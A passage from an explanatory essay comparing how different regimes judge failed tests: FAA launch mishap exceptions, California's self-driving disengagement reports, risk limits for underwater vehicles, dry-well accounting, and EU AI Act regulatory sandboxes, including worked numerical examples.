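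The conditions about harm leave out some kinds of disruption to other people. In early 2025, two Starships exploded over busy airspace, and airliners changed course to avoid the debris. *We're Too Close to the Debris* (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026) reports that one airliner was running low on fuel, so its pilot declared an emergency and flew 283 passengers through a debris zone to reach an airport. The exception's conditions mention injuries, outside property and stray debris but not diverted flights, so disruption alone would not disqualify a failure.

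The FAA's *Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2026), from a committee of industry and government members, argues that the definition of a mishap still discourages companies from failing safely unless they have made extensive arrangements with the FAA beforehand. It recommends deleting the two parts of the definition that cover unplanned damage to a company's own property and unplanned loss of its own vehicle. Companies would then treat such failures as "anomalies", with no formal mishap investigation.

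This change would make more failures less burdensome, which should encourage testing. It would also reduce the incentive to write down a test's objectives and expected outcomes in advance. Companies that would benefit from the change helped recommend it. In August 2026 the definition still had all nine parts.

### Self-driving cars: counting interventions

California used to require companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to record each *disengagement*. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined this as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required it. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the results every year alongside the miles driven. The California DMV (2026) announced that cars with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November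 30, 2025.

Anyone comparing companies by miles per disengagement could easily rank them in the wrong order. Suppose company A's system needs one intervention every 20,000 miles on quiet roads and one every 500 miles in difficult conditions such as fog or heavy traffic. Company B's system is twice as good in both. A does 1% of its testing in difficult conditions and B does half. (The numbers are invented.)

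| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per intervention, quiet roads | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Miles per intervention, difficult conditions | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share of miles in difficult conditions | 1% | 50% |
| Interventions per 100,000 miles | 7 | 51 |
| Miles per intervention, overall | 14,400 | 1,950 |

B has the better system and is probably learning more about its weaknesses, yet its overall figure is about seven times worse. It could improve that figure by staying out of the fog. It could also tell its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would be dangerous.

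The California DMV wanted the reports to help it oversee safety. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped them because they included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. The department adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*.

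A company must now report a test driver's intervention only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevented the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. For example, it must report a takeover if a fault disabled the cameras, but not if the driver was uneasy about fog. The new data also cover hard braking and vehicles that become stuck, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*.

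Classifying interventions by cause removes much of the penalty for cautious drivers, but not all of the penalty for testing in difficult conditions, because rain and glare can cause real malfunctions too. A fair comparison would still need separate figures for quiet roads and difficult conditions.

The new rule also gives companies a reason to describe a borderline case as a precaution. If a car starts to turn too early and the driver stops it, the company has to decide whether the system malfunctioning or the driver being careful explains the stop, and it has to report only a malfunction. The DMV can ask for details of particular incidents on public roads, so it can check some of these decisions. The companies had asked for the narrower measure, arguing that the old one made them report too many routine events.

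### Underwater vehicles: a tolerable chance of loss

A robot submarine is itself the main thing at risk, so its owner cannot excuse a loss by keeping the damage inside a safe area. The owner can instead decide beforehand how large a chance of loss to accept. Britain's National Oceanography Centre had reason to consider this after losing its submarine Autosub2 under an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005.

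*Predicting risk in missions under sea ice with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Griffiths and Brito, 2008) proposes a process in which the owner sets a tolerable probability of losing the vehicle, and engineers use the vehicle's reliability to estimate whether the planned missions stay below it. This is a management procedure rather than a law, so an owner can change the limit for a more valuable mission.

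The probability of loss is hard to estimate because few vehicles have been lost. Griffiths and Trembanis point out in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* that this probability depends on the vehicle's history of faults, where it is operating, and how the two interact. A fault that is a nuisance in open water, where the vehicle can surface and wait for its ship, may lead to its loss under ice.

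Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, therefore used failures that had not sunk the vehicle. They gave eight experts the 63 faults and incidents in the history of Autosub3, the Centre's next submarine, and asked how likely each would be to cause the loss of the vehicle. They then estimated how the vehicle's chance of survival falls with distance, using a method based on the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live.

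A simplified version of the calculation is

chance of surviving to distance x = product over faults before x of (1 − p / n)

where p is the judged chance that a fault would lose the vehicle and n is the number of past missions that had gone at least as far as the point where the fault occurred. Suppose one fault appeared at 20 km, which 40 missions had reached, and the experts gave it a 50% chance of causing a loss under ice. It multiplies the chance of survival by 1 − 0.5/40, or 0.9875. The same fault at 100 km, which only five missions had reached, multiplies it by 0.9. The estimate for a long mission can therefore depend heavily on a few faults and on the experts' opinions of them.

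Brito and colleagues applied their method to missions planned for Autosub3 under Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica in early 2009. Griffiths writes in *Results of Expert Judgments* that the estimated risk was an important factor in managing the campaign. Autosub3 came back, but this hardly tests the estimate, because even a vehicle with a 20% chance of being lost during such a campaign would return four times out of five. Brito and Griffiths later developed a Bayesian method for the same problem (*A Bayesian approach to predicting risk of loss*, 2016).

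If a vehicle does not return, a written record of the risk the owner accepted gives some protection against outcome bias. The limit also makes it possible to plan a whole campaign. With a 3% chance of loss per dive, three dives carry a total risk of 8.7% and four carry 11.5%, so a 10% limit allows three.

The limit does not determine which three dives to make. Suppose the owner sets a limit of 3% per dive, with the earlier figures of $80,000 in ship time for each dive and a $5 million loss if the submarine disappears. A dive with a 2% risk and measurements worth $50,000 is within the limit but loses $130,000 on average. A dive with a 4% risk and measurements worth $1 million is over the limit but gains $720,000 on average. An owner who applies one limit to every mission will approve some dives that lose money on average and reject some that gain it.

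### Dry wells: an expense or an asset

Accountants also have to decide whether a failed well was a loss or part of the cost of finding oil. The main US rule is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulation *Financial accounting and reporting for oil and gas producing activities* (eCFR), which lets companies choose between two methods.

Under the *successful efforts* method, an oil company charges the cost of a dry exploratory well against its profit immediately (AccountingTools, *Successful efforts method definition*). Under the *full cost* method, it adds that cost to a pool of exploration costs (IB Interview Questions), which it records as an asset and charges against profit gradually as it produces oil.

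Suppose a company drills five exploratory wells at $10 million each. Four are dry, and the fifth finds a field that earns $12 million a year, before drilling costs, for the next ten years. The company produces the same amount of oil each year and pays no tax.

| $ million | Year of drilling | Each of the next ten years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | −50 | +12 | +70 |
| Profit, successful efforts | −40 | +11 | +70 |
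| Profit, full cost | 0 | +7 | +70 |

The wells, the oil and the cash are the same under both methods, but successful efforts shows a $40 million loss in the first year and the other method shows none. Successful efforts therefore gives a manager whose bonus is tied to that year's profit much more reason to avoid exploring.

Under full cost, a company has to write off any part of the pool that exceeds a ceiling based mainly on the value of its proved reserves. If all five wells had been dry, a company with no other oil would have had to write off the whole $50 million. A company with valuable fields elsewhere in the same country might have kept the full cost of the dry wells on its books as an asset, because those fields would have raised its ceiling.

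This argument is old. In 1977, Staats, the US Comptroller General, reported to Congress on the accounts of Shell, which used successful efforts, and Houston Oil and Minerals, which used full cost. Producers that drill similar wells in the same areas can still report very different results because of their accounting method, according to RBN Energy's *Why accounting methods matter*. SEC guidance lets companies switch from full cost to successful efforts without a letter from their accountants explaining why the new method is preferable, but requires one for the reverse switch.

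Successful efforts accounting treats each well according to its own result, while full cost accounting treats it as part of a wider search. Full cost is closer to how exploration works, because nobody could have known in advance which of the five wells to drill. But it treats a dry well that ruled out a large area the same as one drilled in the wrong place by mistake. Neither method counts the money a dry well saves the neighbors who wait and learn from it.

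Under successful efforts, a company's reported profit also depends on how it labels a dry well. The company expenses a dry exploratory well but records a dry development well, one drilled to produce from a known field, as an asset. In the example, labeling one of the dry wells a development well would improve the first year's profit by $10 million.

### AI sandboxes: following the agreed plan

A *regulatory sandbox* is a program in which a company develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision. The EU's AI Act provides for sandboxes in which companies can test AI systems before selling them. Under Article 57, the authorities cannot fine a company for breaking the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and terms and follows their guidance in good faith. The company remains liable for any damage the experiment does to other people.

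Suppose a company wants to test a system that screens job applicants. The test is worth €30,000 to the company and costs €10,000 to run. There is a 5% chance that the system breaks the Act and harms applicants, in which case the company would face a €1 million fine and owe the applicants €200,000. Outside the sandbox, the company would lose €40,000 on average, so it would not run the test. Inside the sandbox, it would still owe compensation but no fine, so it would gain €10,000 on average. If the compensation were €600,000, the company would lose €10,000 on average even inside the sandbox, and would not run the test.

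The AI Act's approach differs from the FAA's exception, which a company loses if its test does any damage to outside property. A dented fence could turn an exempt failure into a mishap under the FAA's rule, while under the AI Act the company would pay for the fence and keep its protection from fines. Liability adjusts to the size of the harm, but it works only if the people harmed can find out what happened and prove it, and a job applicant, for example, may never learn that a faulty system rejected her.

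Few companies can use this protection yet. The AI Act originally required every member state to have at least one sandbox by August 2, 2026, according to the law firm CMS. Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Omnibus Deal Reveals Enforcement Fragmentation Risk* reports that a political agreement in May 2026 moved the deadline to August 2, 2027. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* records that some of the law's changes to sandbox access and real-world testing have applied since August 2, 2026. The plans also include an EU-level sandbox, which the Commission's AI Office would run from 2028.

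*The Empty Sandbox* (Shaping Tomorrow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 only a handful of countries, led by Spain, were running real sandbox programs, and most were still not building one. It also warns that regulators often lack staff and expertise, and that companies may pick the most permissive country. A company that does so can get protection for a weak plan.

Tying protection to a plan can also hinder good research. If the third day of a trial shows that the agreed measure is useless, the company should change it, but it risks losing its protection unless the authority agrees. An understaffed authority may take weeks to answer.

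### How the stand-ins compare

| Rule | What the outsider checks | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| FAA exception | Declaration in advance, and no specified harm to outsiders | Whether the test was worth running, and disruption such as diverted flights |
| California, old rule | Number of interventions | How difficult the conditions were |
| California, new rule | Whether the system malfunctioned | Bad decisions that the company calls precautions |
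| Submarine risk limit | Estimated chance of loss | What the mission could discover |
| Successful efforts | Whether the well found oil | What a dry well ruled out |
| Full cost | Whether the well was part of a search, and the value of all reserves | Whether the well was sensible |
| AI Act sandbox | Whether the company followed the plan | Good reasons to change the plan |

None of these checks measures learning. Of the two failed $500 plates from the first section, one stopped the company from building a useless production line, and the other repeated a known mistake with units of volume. Both stayed inside the laboratory, both cost an amount the company could afford to lose, and the company could have declared both in advance, so those three tests cannot distinguish them. Successful efforts accounting would charge both against profit, and full cost accounting would put both in the pool.

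California's new test does separate the two failures, because confusing two units is a malfunction and using an unsuitable ingredient is not. But it would also have counted the first faulty volume conversion against GPT-5, even if that error had led to a useful repair. It would not count against a system that ran a plate on perfect equipment only to repeat a settled result. Such a plate would also pass every test of declaration, containment and tolerable loss, even though it would waste $500.

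This is not a defect in the rules, because the FAA's rules are meant to protect the public and accounting rules are meant to inform investors. Neither purpose depends much on whether a company spends its own money on pointless tests, but a laboratory that pays for the tests has reason to care.

Requiring companies to declare failures in advance can also make the exceptions less likely to cover surprising ones. If a company thinks a part has a 50% chance of breaking, it will probably remember to declare that failure, and the break carries 1 bit of surprise. A break that it thought had a 2% chance carries 5.6 bits, but the company may not have thought to ask for an exception. To avoid this, a company could declare every part it can think of. The FAA would still check each exception for safety, but the declaration would no longer show which failures the company had expected.

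Several of these systems require people to learn from failures, but mostly afterward and not as a condition for excusing them. SpaceX had to find the root cause of Flight 12's failure before it could fly again, which makes an identical failure less likely. The AI Act requires the authority to write a report on each sandbox project's results and lessons, but the protection from fines does not depend on that report. The submarine method uses past failures most directly, because a fault on one mission changes the estimated chance of loss that the owner sees before approving the next.
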